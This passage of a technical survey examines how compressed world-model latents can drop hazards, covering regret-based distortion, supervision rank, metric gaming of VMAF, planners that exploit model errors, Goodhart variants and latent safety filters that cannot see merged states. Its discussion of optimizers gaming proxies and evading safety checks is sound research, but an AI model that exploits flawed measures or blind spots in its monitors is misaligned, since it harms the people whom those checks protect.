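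Arumugam and Van Roy consider an environment made of many separate parts, in which part $n$ can add at most $1/n$ to the reward at each step. If the designer tolerates some distortion, the agent can ignore every part numbered above some threshold. At any tolerance, the agent can also ignore a part that adds nothing to the reward, even if that part contains people. They also prove that the simplification lowers the reward by at most $2H\sqrt{D}$ per episode of $H$ steps, where $D$ is the tolerated distortion, but this bound doesn't cover any harm that the reward leaves out.

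These results concern compressing a model of the environment rather than an image. Grimm and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the state, and leave open whether their loss could also train an encoder. MuZero, however, learns its latent representation and its model together.

### Regret as distortion

**Regret** is the difference between the reward from the best action and the reward from the action taken. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, use its square as a distortion measure, for an agent that has to decide how much to find out about an unfamiliar environment. The agent minimizes

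$$I(\mathcal{E};A) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{r}(A_\star) - \bar{r}(A))^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment, $A$ the action the agent aims to learn, $A_\star$ the best action and $\bar{r}$ the average reward. The designer sets $\beta$ to express how much lost reward is acceptable for easier learning.

If an encoder's distortion measure is regret, two situations can share a latent with no distortion when the same action is best in both. Suppose the warehouse robot can take a short aisle or a detour. A trip through the short aisle earns 10 points, or 4 if a pallet or trolley is in the way, and the detour earns 8. A person in the aisle doesn't slow the robot, so driving past them also earns 10. With the same frequencies as before, a latent that omits everything loses an average of 1.2 points per trip, because the robot must take the same route every time. Adding pallets and trolleys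 to the latent reduces the regret to zero. Adding people can't reduce it further, so an ideal encoder omits them at any value of $\beta$.

Now suppose the designers add a penalty of $c$ points for hitting someone, which happens on 5 percent of trips past a person. Driving past a person then earns $10 - 0.05c$ on average, which is better than the detour as long as $c$ is below 40. With a penalty of 30, the reward includes collisions, but the short aisle is still the best choice with or without a person in it, so the encoder can still drop people with zero regret. Value equivalence is stricter here, because the two situations now have different expected rewards, 10 and 8.5, and the model has to predict both. A designer who uses regret has to check that the penalty is large enough to change what the robot should do.

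### The worst case over a family of tasks

Designers often don't know every future task when they train an encoder. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, therefore define distortion by the task that suffers most:

$$D(X,Z) = \sup_{Y\in\mathcal{F}}\big(R[Y\mid Z] - R[Y\mid X]\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of tasks, and $R[Y\mid X]$ is the lowest average loss achievable when predicting the answer $Y$ from $X$. If the distortion is at most $\delta$, compression raises this lowest loss by at most $\delta$ for every task in the family.

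Dubois and colleagues define such a family by the changes that don't affect the answer to any of its tasks, such as small rotations, because no one can list every task. Images that differ only in those ways form a group. The hardest task in the family is to name an image's group, because the group contains all the information the image has about any other task in the family. The lowest possible rate is then the entropy of the group label minus $\delta$. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, if the order of the tosses doesn't matter to any task, the encoder needs to keep only the number of heads, which takes about 6 bits instead of 1,000.

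With images, engineers specify the changes through **data augmentation**, which is training on randomly altered copies, such as cropped or brightened ones. The encoder learns to keep whatever identifies the original image behind an altered copy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the resulting compressor used less than a thousandth of the bits that JPEG needs, without reducing classification accuracy. It also greatly reduced the number of bits needed for other datasets that it had not been trained on.

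Choosing the augmentations means choosing which differences don't matter, which is again a value choice. If they include changes in brightness, a task such as noticing that the lights have failed falls outside the family, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Including mirror images would likewise exclude telling a left arrow from a right one. To get the thousandfold saving, Dubois and colleagues treated an image and its caption as equivalent. The family then contains only tasks that someone could do from the caption, which usually excludes detecting a thin cable because people seldom mention one in a caption.

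Even for tasks inside the family, the guarantee is weaker than "worst case" suggests, because each task's loss is an average over images. An encoder can satisfy it while dropping a rare hazard, as it can with a tolerance on Hamming error. If the hazard appears in 1 frame in 1,000, any $\delta$ above 0.011 bits allows this. Setting $\delta$ to zero prevents it but slightly raises the rate.

### How many targets a world model needs

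A reward is a single number, so an encoder trained to predict it may learn only one fact about a situation. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested this on a small Dreamer-style world model. Four slowly changing quantities, all needed for the task, determined part of each 64-by-64-pixel image, and a distractor that varied much more determined the rest.

Vakalis measured what the latent kept by using a linear formula to estimate the four quantities from it. The estimates were scored by $R^2$, the share of the quantities' variation that they explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Estimates made directly from the image scored about 0.85, so the information was available to the encoder.

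The latent scored only 0.10 for all four quantities together when the value target was a single weighted sum of them, compared with 0.765 when the target contained all four. The latent trained on the weighted sum did keep some of that sum, with an $R^2$ of 0.487. In a control experiment, Vakalis made the reward depend on the distractor instead, and the latent recovered the distractor with an $R^2$ of 0.874. The value target could therefore shape the latent, and it did so just as readily when it depended on a useless quantity.

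The single-value and four-quantity conditions also differed in how the model encoded and predicted the target, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of targets made the difference. Vakalis tested this better in a second experiment, which kept the design the same and varied the number of independent targets from one to four. The number of quantities found in the latent matched the number of targets each time. Giving a single target more weight didn't add a second quantity, and shuffling the targets across images removed the effect. When the targets went through the model's value predictor, the average counts over three runs were the same, but the recovery was weaker.

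Vakalis calls the number of independent targets the **supervision rank**. In the linear case it is the rank of the targets' covariance matrix, so a target that is a weighted sum of the others doesn't increase the rank. For example, delivery time in minutes and in seconds together have a supervision rank of one. Grimm and colleagues prove a similar result for value equivalence, where adding a function that is a weighted sum of existing ones rules out no further models.

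This means that a reward such as "parcels delivered minus ten times collisions" may lead the encoder to keep only the total. Giving the total more weight in the loss won't separate its parts. Predicting parcels and collisions as separate targets might, and designers could also add hazard labels as targets. The rule isn't universal, though, because, as Vakalis points out, a nonlinear reward can depend on several quantities in ways that this count misses.

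Other training signals can also make extra targets unnecessary, so supervision rank matters for the information those signals leave out. In a control task where every frame showed all four quantities clearly, reconstruction alone was enough to encode all of them in the latent. A model with a single value target then earned at least 90 percent of the reward earned with the full set of targets.

Vakalis also found a quantity that training could have captured but didn't. A different world model learned by next-token prediction, predicting each symbol in a recording from the symbols before it. A hidden coefficient determined how strongly one signal depended on its own previous value. No single frame revealed the coefficient, but a simple statistic over successive frames recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.81. Using the coefficient would have lowered the total loss by only 0.32 to 0.35 percent, and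 none of the five models trained this way encoded it detectably in its latent.

Vakalis trained the model with a dedicated target for the coefficient, keeping the design, data and training length the same. One run reached an $R^2$ of 0.78. Another memorized its training episodes and learned the coefficient properly only after Vakalis gave the target ten times the weight. So the model had the capacity to learn the coefficient, but the original loss rewarded learning it too little.

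Vakalis tested whether the loss predicts which signal an encoder will rely on, using a quantity available directly from the image and, less easily, from changes over time. The prediction, fixed in advance, was that the model would rely on whichever signal would raise the loss more if removed. But it relied on the image in both settings, even when removing the other signal would have raised the loss more. Near the point where models start to pick up the harder signal, 9 of 20 training runs with the same design and data did so. An engineer who finds a hazard in one trained latent would therefore have to check again after retraining.

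All this evidence comes from small models and synthetic environments, and Vakalis makes no claim about natural images. The hidden-coefficient result is exploratory and comes from a single environment. A low $R^2$ doesn't prove that a latent has lost a quantity, because the linear formula can miss information stored nonlinearly. The experiments measured what latents contained rather than accidents, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for how often real robots lose hazards this way.

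### Errors in the reward

In *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021), the designer expresses preferences through a reward function, and the distortion measure follows from the loss in performance. The advantage is that designers have one statement of values to review instead of two. But because the encoder is trained to keep information relevant to the reward, an error in the reward function affects what the robot perceives as well as what it chooses.

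The mistake can also persist after the designers correct the reward. Suppose they train the warehouse robot's encoder with no penalty for collisions, freeze it, and later set the penalty to 200. Driving past a person now earns 0 points on average, so the robot should take the detour. But the frozen encoder still maps a person and an empty aisle to the same latent. Given that latent, the short aisle earns 8.3 points on average and the detour earns 8, so the robot keeps driving past people.

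An encoder trained on pixel error might have kept the information about the person anyway, and the designers could then have retrained only the planner. Here they have to retrain the encoder too. Under the corrected reward, distinguishing people from empty aisles would save 0.8 points per trip, so training would then favor an encoder that does so.

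## What happens when a distortion measure is optimized hard

Goodhart's law can affect an encoder when engineers train or tune it to score well on the distortion measure, and again when a planner searches for actions whose predicted latents score well. Compression researchers have good evidence, including tests with viewers, that tuning can raise a score without improving the picture. The evidence on planners is newer, and the clearest of it is about errors in the predictor rather than hazards that the encoder dropped.

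### Tuning against a video quality score

Netflix's video quality score, VMAF, compares a processed video with the original. It combines several measurements, such as how much detail survives, using a formula fitted to viewers' ratings. High-quality pictures normally score about 85 to 95. Engineers use VMAF to compare codecs, the programs that compress and decompress video, so codec developers have a reason to raise their scores by any available means.

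Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, found that adjusting a video's contrast before compression could raise its VMAF score. On one of their four test videos, VMAF rose from 68 to 74, while SSIM, an older similarity measure, fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. They warned that developers could use this to cheat in codec comparisons.

Netflix later released VMAF NEG, short for "no enhancement gain", to resist such tricks. Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) tested both versions in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*. They applied common image filters to 618 videos and searched for the settings that raised VMAF most, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mixes and mutates the best settings found so far. The most effective filter increases contrast separately in each small region of the picture. Its median gain was 50.2 percent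 and its largest was 218.8 percent. Gains were about as large when the team also compressed the videos.

The team then showed 114 people pairs of differently filtered versions of six videos and asked which looked better. Viewers chose the unfiltered original in 58.3 percent of its comparisons, although filtering had raised VMAF by 46 percent on average. However, viewers ranked one filter, which remaps the brightness range, highest, so not every gain was spurious. A combination of brightness correction and sharpening ranked last, but it had raised VMAF NEG the most in a test on 22 videos, by 5.9 percent on average and 23.6 percent at most. The filter settings may have differed between the two tests. The viewer study used only six videos, but its result fits the team's observation that picture quality usually fell when VMAF rose by more than 50 points.

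Small changes can also raise VMAF if an optimizer chooses them pixel by pixel. Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, raised VMAF by about 60 percent by changing the brightness of part of an image by around 10 units out of 255. The image looked almost the same. They also started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise VMAF, with 100 as the stopping point. The resulting images were poor copies of the original.

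These experiments changed the picture before it reached the encoder. Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, instead retrained either the encoder or the decoder of three neural image codecs to maximize VMAF NEG, keeping the bit rate within 1 percent of its original value. As an independent check they used PSNR, a logarithmic measure of squared error in which a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.

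Retraining the encoder raised VMAF NEG by 2 to 4 points in every codec but lowered PSNR by 1.7 to 3.3 decibels, which corresponds to roughly one and a half to two times the squared error. Retraining the decoder did far more damage. In one codec, PSNR fell from 31.55 to 13.86 decibels while VMAF NEG rose from 79.8 to 85.1, and the pictures showed horizontal lines and ringing around edges. Only the encoder result applies to a robot that discards its decoder. Even that result doesn't prove the latent lost information, because a different decoder might have recovered more.

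Fingscheidt and colleagues address this by mixing measures. Their distortion term was 20 percent squared error, 40 percent VMAF NEG and 40 percent a structural similarity measure. With this mixture, the same codec's encoder kept about three-fifths of the gain in VMAF NEG and lost less than half a decibel. They judged the pictures by eye, without a panel of viewers. A mixture protects a thin cable only if at least one of its measures penalizes losing the cable enough.

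### Learned similarity measures and latent prediction

Some quality scores, like perceptual losses, compare the features a neural network extracts from two images. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics* (Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin, 2022) tested two of these, LPIPS and DISTS, along with two hand-designed measures, VIF and HaarPSI. For each measure, a small network was trained to alter images before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would score better. This preprocessing improved LPIPS by up to 36.8 percent and VIF by up to 98 percent.

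A group of 531 people then compared altered and unaltered images. The altered image had the better LPIPS score in 90 percent of pairs, but people preferred it in 32 percent. For VIF, the figures were 76 percent and 1 percent. PSNR and SSIM best exposed the manipulation, but DISTS did not detect images tuned for LPIPS, possibly because the two metrics have similar designs. If an engineer trains an encoder on one feature-based loss and validates it with another, the validation may therefore miss the same faults as the training loss.

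None of these experiments tested whether a hazard disappeared, and a high score would not rule that out. Suppose a 512 by 512 pixel medical scan contains a nodule covering 20 pixels, with a contrast of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reconstruction that omits the nodule but is otherwise perfect has a PSNR of about 55 decibels, far above the 31 to 35 decibels of the untuned codecs in Fingscheidt's experiment. This calculation is not clinical evidence, but it shows that a score based on average error cannot certify that a scan has kept a small nodule.

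Latent prediction, which has no decoder and no fixed target, can fail more completely. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training LeWorldModel without SIGReg, the penalty that keeps its latents varied. The prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but the latents collapsed and the planner's success rate dropped on every task.

### A planner that searches the latent

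A planner that receives only the latent cannot distinguish a safe state from a harmful one with the same latent. Whether more search makes this problem worse depends on how the hidden hazard relates to the planner's objective.

Suppose 2 percent of a warehouse robot's candidate routes pass dangerously close to a person, and the latent omits that person. If these routes are no faster or slower than the others, a planner that picks the fastest candidate chooses a dangerous one 2 percent of the time, however many it compares. But the dangerous routes may well be faster, for example because the person is standing in the short aisle. If they are always the fastest, a planner that compares 10 random candidates picks one 18 percent of the time, and a planner that compares 300 does so 99.8 percent of the time. If they are always the slowest, more search makes the robot safer. The harmful case seems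 common enough to worry about, because keeping clear of people usually takes longer.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a more general result. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, and long tails favour Goodhart effects. A hidden hazard produces a long tail because the gap is usually zero but occasionally enormous.

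Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of longer search. Their main planner, which used the cross-entropy method, sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new ones resembling those, and repeated this 30 times. The team executed the current plan after every round. When the task was to steer through a door in a wall, success peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Of the 122 problems the planner had solved at some point, its final plans failed on 64.

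This happened in only seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, where the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. Replanning also helped. On the wall task, the standard procedure, which stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the robot plan again, reached 88 percent success with the second plan.

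A predictor error, not merged states, caused the failure on the wall task. The agent moved twice as far in the training images as in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated the effect of actions and the planner chose actions that were too large. Success rose to 82 percent when Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which the planner repeatedly selects action sequences where the model's error happens to be favourable.

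Tian and colleagues' own remedy needs no corrected data. A small network estimates the actions that would connect each pair of successive predicted latents, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match those estimates. This raised success on the wall task from 39 to 76 percent. It would probably not help with a merged hazard, because if the latent omits a person, a route past that person can still have actions and latents that are consistent with each other.

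Other studies trace failures to the latent or to the way planners measure distance in it. Min and colleagues scored 300 action sequences from each starting point twice, first with the predicted latent and then with the encoded image of the real outcome. On a block-pushing task, using real outcomes raised LeWorldModel's rank correlation between latent cost and physical error from 0.19 to 0.63, so prediction caused much of the failure. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the correlation stayed near zero even with real outcomes, and latent cost was uninformative in all five types of world model they tried. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) likewise found, using real images, that two pretrained encoders did not consistently order positions by the distance a ball had to travel to the goal.

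A latent cost can also be lower for a failed outcome than for a successful one. *PhyLatent* (2026) re-examined decisions from failed attempts at the cube task. In one, a different plan from the same state would have succeeded, but when the researchers encoded both real outcomes, the failed one had the lower cost. They chose these decisions from failed attempts, so the example shows that such reversals occur but not how often.

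*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest case to a merged hazard. A planner has to move a red ball to a target while a white ball bounces on its own. LeWorldModel's latents varied, as SIGReg requires, but distances between them had almost no correlation with the red ball's position (−0.001), compared with 0.40 for the white ball. The planner reached the target in 1.1 percent of trials. When the team also trained the latent to reveal both balls' positions, success rose to 92.4 percent. The instructions were to avoid the white ball, but the score counted only arrivals, so the experiment did not measure collisions. It supports the claim that a planner disregards what its latent distances don't reflect. None of these planner studies tested whether search favours hazards that an encoder has merged with safe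 states.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that optimizing an incomplete goal can be arbitrarily harmful. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. The state of the world $s$ must satisfy $C(s) \le 0$, and $C$ also rises with each attribute, which forces trade-offs. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot maximizes a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

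Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles at some state, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest value. Otherwise the robot could lower an ignored attribute further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

The second theorem concerns how far utility can fall. It assumes that for every utility level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. Then for any $u$ and any ignored attribute, optimization eventually brings utility to $u$ or below, provided the attribute's lowest value is low enough. In the paper's example, a recommendation system maximizes advertising revenue and engagement but ignores content diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises at first and then falls.

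The first theorem carries over to an encoder whose components compete for bits. Take the earlier example with 3 bits and variances of 16 for distance, 4 for slope and 0.25 for a cable. Suppose errors on the cable really matter 64 times as much as other errors, but the measure ignores the cable. As training improves the score, the encoder might pass through these allocations:

| Bits (distance, slope, cable) | Error counted by the measure | True cost |
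|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 17 | 18 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 18 |

The first improvement halves the true loss and the second doubles it back to its original value, although measured distortion falls both times. The same happens with any weight on the cable up to the threshold of 4.

The second theorem applies less well to encoders because their errors are bounded. The error on the cable never exceeds its variance of 0.25, so it adds at most 16 to the true cost. That bound assumes the robot meets hazards at a fixed rate, but a planner can change that rate. In the route example, increasing the number of random candidates from one to 300 multiplied the number of dangerous choices by about 50 with the same encoder.

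The bits also have to be scarce, and they were not scarce in the maze model that lost its block. In other cases, keeping a hazard may take no extra bits. If a cable always hangs from a beam that the encoder has to describe anyway, the cable's position can be inferred from the description of the beam, and the theorem's assumption that every attribute uses up resources fails.

In one remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, a person regularly updates the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most for the resources it uses. An engineer who knew that the cable mattered could do the same by giving it a weight at the second allocation in the table.

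### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal. All four can affect encoders or the planners that use them, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Regressional** Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest score also selects for a lucky error. When the error varies as much as the goal and both are normally distributed, an encoder that scores 2 points above average on the measure is, on average, only 1 point above average on the goal. Any imperfect measure has this effect. In figures from Tian and colleagues for a planner searching in a latent space, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs after 10 rounds on the wall task,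 but only 44 percent did after 20 rounds.

**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change can be sudden. The images that Kuznetsov and colleagues produced from noise are a plausible example, since they look nothing like the videos whose ratings were used to train VMAF. Another comes from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, in which Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model of a simulated car on data that never showed the car entering one hazardous area. When the model had to predict the car entering that area, it instead predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

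In **causal** Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing the goal. Poor compression blurs edges, so sharp edges usually indicate a good copy, but sharpening a blurred picture doesn't restore the lost detail. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that VMAF favours sharp edges, and viewers ranked the combination that included sharpening last. Causal Goodhart is a reasonable interpretation of the measured score gains and viewers' choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned reward may favour length, and optimizing for that reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

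**Adversarial** Goodhart requires another party with a different goal. Codec developers have the motive and the means to tune their codecs to a quality measure, and according to the 2022 study of learned measures, the AV1 video codec includes an option for tuning to VMAF. A supplier of robot encoders who is paid for low average error could remove capacity that the encoder needs to represent rare hazards. Someone could also disguise an obstacle so that the encoder merges it with empty space. There is no direct evidence yet for either robot case.

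### Where the comparison with rewards weakens

Squared error is unlike most rewards because only an exact copy achieves its best value. When an encoder that minimizes squared error loses a hazard, the cause is therefore usually a limited rate rather than too much optimization. VMAF is more like a reward. With VMAF's usual cap of 100 switched off, an altered image that Kuznetsov and colleagues produced scored 134, higher than a perfect copy. Latent prediction also resembles a reward, because training can lower the loss by changing the target.

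A frozen encoder always treats the same image the same way, whereas a policy that is still learning from a flawed reward can keep finding new ways to exploit it. An engineer who discovers that the encoder doesn't distinguish a cable from clear air can expect the fault to persist and add a sensor to cover it. However, a planner that uses the encoder can still adapt, because it can search for situations in which the omission improves its score.

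This difference shrinks if the company retrains the encoder on the robot's own recordings. A planner that avoids crowded aisles will record few people, so the next encoder will be penalized less for leaving them out of its latent. This is plausible because rare hazards contribute little to average distortion, but none of the experiments above tested it.

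## What safety checks after the encoder cannot recover

A planner that exploits gaps in its latent would be less dangerous if another component reliably caught its bad choices. A **safety filter** checks each proposed action and replaces those that look unsafe, often with braking. Many newer filters use only the latent, because a hazard such as a spill is hard to write as a formula over positions and speeds. These filters can correct some of the planner's mistakes, but they cannot distinguish between two situations that the encoder has merged.

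### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. If the arm pulls the bottom of the bag up too fast, a spill becomes unavoidable before any sweets leave the bag, so a filter that responds only to a visible spill acts too late.

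The team trained a world model on recordings of successes and failures. They also trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ to give a negative score to latents of images that show a failure and a positive score to the rest. They then computed a value for each latent from the world model's predictions:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the predicted latent after action $a$. The value $V(z)$ is the lowest classifier score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative value means the model predicts that failure is unavoidable. The filter allows the planner's action if the resulting value is positive, and otherwise switches to the action that leads to the highest value.

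In tests by Nakamura and colleagues, the filter cut safety failures by 63.6 percent compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. But they point out that the robot is guaranteed to avoid failure only "in its representation of the world". If a person and an empty aisle have the same latent, they also have the same classifier score, predicted futures and value.

### Fibers and the fiber defect

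The **fiber** of a latent is the set of real states that the encoder maps to it. If an action is safe in some states of a fiber and unsafe in others, a filter on the latent cannot distinguish them. Accepting the action causes harm in the unsafe states, and refusing it stops the robot needlessly in the safe ones.

In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a latent as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it, so one unsafe state rules out every state that shares its latent. This is sound, but it doesn't measure how much worse the hidden state could be.

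Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, supply that measure. Let $h(x)$ be the true safety of state $x$, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't, and pick a reference state $x_z$ on each fiber. The **fiber defect** is

$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\big[h(x_z) - h(x)\big]$$

where the supremum covers every state on the fiber that the robot can reach. Suppose $h$ is a warehouse robot's distance from the edge of a loading dock. If the reference state is 3 metres from the edge, and other states with the same latent are 4, 2 and 0.5 metres away, the defect is 2.5 metres. The state at 4 metres has no effect, because only falls in safety count.

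Unlike expected distortion, which is an average, the fiber defect depends on the worst reachable state, however rare that state is.

### A hidden variable that grows

Mootz and colleagues use a system with two variables to show how badly a latent check can fail. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$, so the latent is $z = x_1$. The variables change at the rates

$$\dot{x}_1 = u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = b\,x_1 - a\,x_2$$

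where $u$ is the control input, and true safety is $h = 1 - x_1 - k\,x_2$ with $k$ positive. If $a$ is negative, $x_2$ grows by itself.

When $a = -0.5$, $k = 0.5$ and the controller does nothing ($u = 0$), $x_1$ stays at 0 in both of the following runs. In the first, $x_2$ also stays at 0, so safety is always 1. In the second, $x_2$ starts at 0.1 and safety is $1 - 0.05\,e^{0.5t}$, which reaches zero after about 6 seconds, falls to −6.4 by 10 seconds, and keeps falling without limit.

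The latent is zero throughout both runs, so a filter that scores safety as $1 - z$ gives both a constant score of 1. The latent model $\dot{z} = u$ is exactly right, so there is no prediction error to signal a problem. Because the two runs produce identical latents and actions at every moment, no monitor that receives only latents and actions can distinguish them, even if it stores the whole history.

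The same thing can happen in the pole-balancing task. Suppose the encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed. The latent model can still be exact, because the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same initial lean, on a track that extends 2 metres either side of the centre. One cart started at rest in the centre, and the other started 1.5 metres out and moving outwards. The latents were identical, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8 seconds.

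### Three conditions for impossibility

Mootz and colleagues define a **certificate** as a function of the latent that never exceeds true safety in any reachable state. When a certificate is positive, the robot really is safe. They prove that no certificate exists for the two-variable system, which meets three conditions:

1. The discarded quantity leaves no trace in the latent, now or later.
2. It is unstable, so small differences grow.
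3. True safety has no lower limit among the reachable states that share a latent.

The last condition rules out a certificate directly, because any number assigned to the latent is too high for some state that the encoder maps to it. The other two conditions allow the robot to drift into such a state without warning.

A conservative guarantee is possible without the third condition. Suppose safety is $1 - x_1 - k\tanh(x_2)$. Since $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, the hidden variable can lower safety by at most $k$, so $1 - z - k$ is a certificate even though $x_2$ is still hidden and unstable. With $k = 0.5$, the robot is safe as long as it keeps $x_1$ at or below 0.5. With $k = 5$, the guarantee requires $x_1$ at or below −4, which might rule out every position where the robot could do useful work. Most physical harms have some upper limit, so for real robots the question is usually whether that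 limit is low enough for the guarantee to be useful.

If the hidden variable does affect the latent, so that $\dot{x}_1 = u + c\,x_2$, an engineer can recover it as $x_2 = (\dot{z} - u)/c$. This works poorly when $c$ is small. With $c = 0.01$, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate of change becomes an error of 0.1 in $x_2$.

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove a sharper result under some further assumptions. Latent guarantees carry over with a finite margin if true safety doesn't depend on any growing mode that the encoder hides. Otherwise, no continuous certificate exists. This requirement is weaker than the one Toso and colleagues proved for stabilizing a system, because a hidden mode may grow as long as safety doesn't depend on it.

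### The transfer bound

If the fiber defect is finite, a guarantee computed on latents also says something about the real robot. Let $\varphi(z)$ be the filter's safety score, and suppose it never exceeds true safety at the reference states. The policy must also keep the score, according to the latent model, from falling faster than $\alpha\varphi$ per second. If the run starts with a score no lower than $-L\gamma/\alpha$, then at every later time

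$$h(x) \;\ge\; \varphi(z) - D(z) \;\ge\; -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar{D}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest gap between the latent's true motion and the model's prediction, $L$ is the steepest slope of $\varphi$, and $\bar{D}$ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. Lutkus and colleagues had already derived the margin for model error, $L\gamma/\alpha$, but the margin for merged states, $\bar{D}$, is new.

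The right-hand side is negative, so by itself the bound only limits how unsafe the robot can become. To guarantee safety, the designer has to make the filter intervene earlier by the full margin, then check that the robot can still satisfy the stricter rule.

The two-variable system shows how large the margin can become even when the hidden variable is stable. Mootz and colleagues set $b = 1$, $k = 0.5$, $u = 0$ and $x_1 = 0.5$, and let $x_2$ start anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8. The constant $x_1$ then pushes $x_2$ towards $0.5/a$. The table gives the defect relative to a reference state with $x_2 = 0$:

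| Decay rate $a$ of the hidden variable | Filter's score | Fiber defect | Worst true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | no limit | no limit |

The model error is zero in every row. An engineer who checked only the filter's score and the latent model's accuracy could not tell a robot that stays safe from one that doesn't.

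### Learned cart-pole encoders

Mootz and colleagues also estimated both margins for trained encoders, each of which compressed the cart-pole's four state variables into a latent of two numbers. They trained 30 "plain" encoders to predict the latent's motion and imitate an expert controller, and another 30 with an added **safety readout**, a loss that requires the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent with a linear formula.

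The typical error in the recovered position fell from 13.9 centimetres to 0.6, with no loss in imitation. The model error did not reflect this improvement. It was slightly larger on average for the encoders with the readout (1.29 against 0.96), and the two groups' ranges overlapped. The estimated fiber defect separated the groups, with medians of 0.803 for the plain encoders and 0.032 for those with the readout, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends.

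The team then found that, with both margins applied, the filter could still classify some states as safe for 29 of the 30 encoders with the readout, but for none of the 29 plain encoders they could assess. The count for the readout encoders depends on $\alpha$, which the designer chooses. It rose from 3 of 30 at $\alpha = 1$ to 30 of 30 at $\alpha = 8$, while the count for the plain encoders stayed at zero.

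The worst pairs of states with nearly the same latent determine the guarantee. In those pairs, one cart was near the centre of the 4-metre track and the other was about 1.5 metres from the centre, even though the average error was only 13.9 centimetres.

This experiment measured which encoders support a guarantee, not which ones cause accidents. The controllers built on 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in every test. The exception was a plain encoder, whose cart reached the end of the track while the filter's score was still 0.26. Nobody built a working filter from these encoders, and the margins are estimates from samples. The encoders also received the true physical state, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

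### Adding caution after the encoder

Some newer filters become more cautious when the world model proves unreliable. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each predicted latent with the latent the encoder computes from the next image. When the two differ, their filter considers a wider range of possible latents and acts on the worst. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit under the older filters. One older filter relied on disagreement among several predictors, which stayed low even though all the predictors were wrong.

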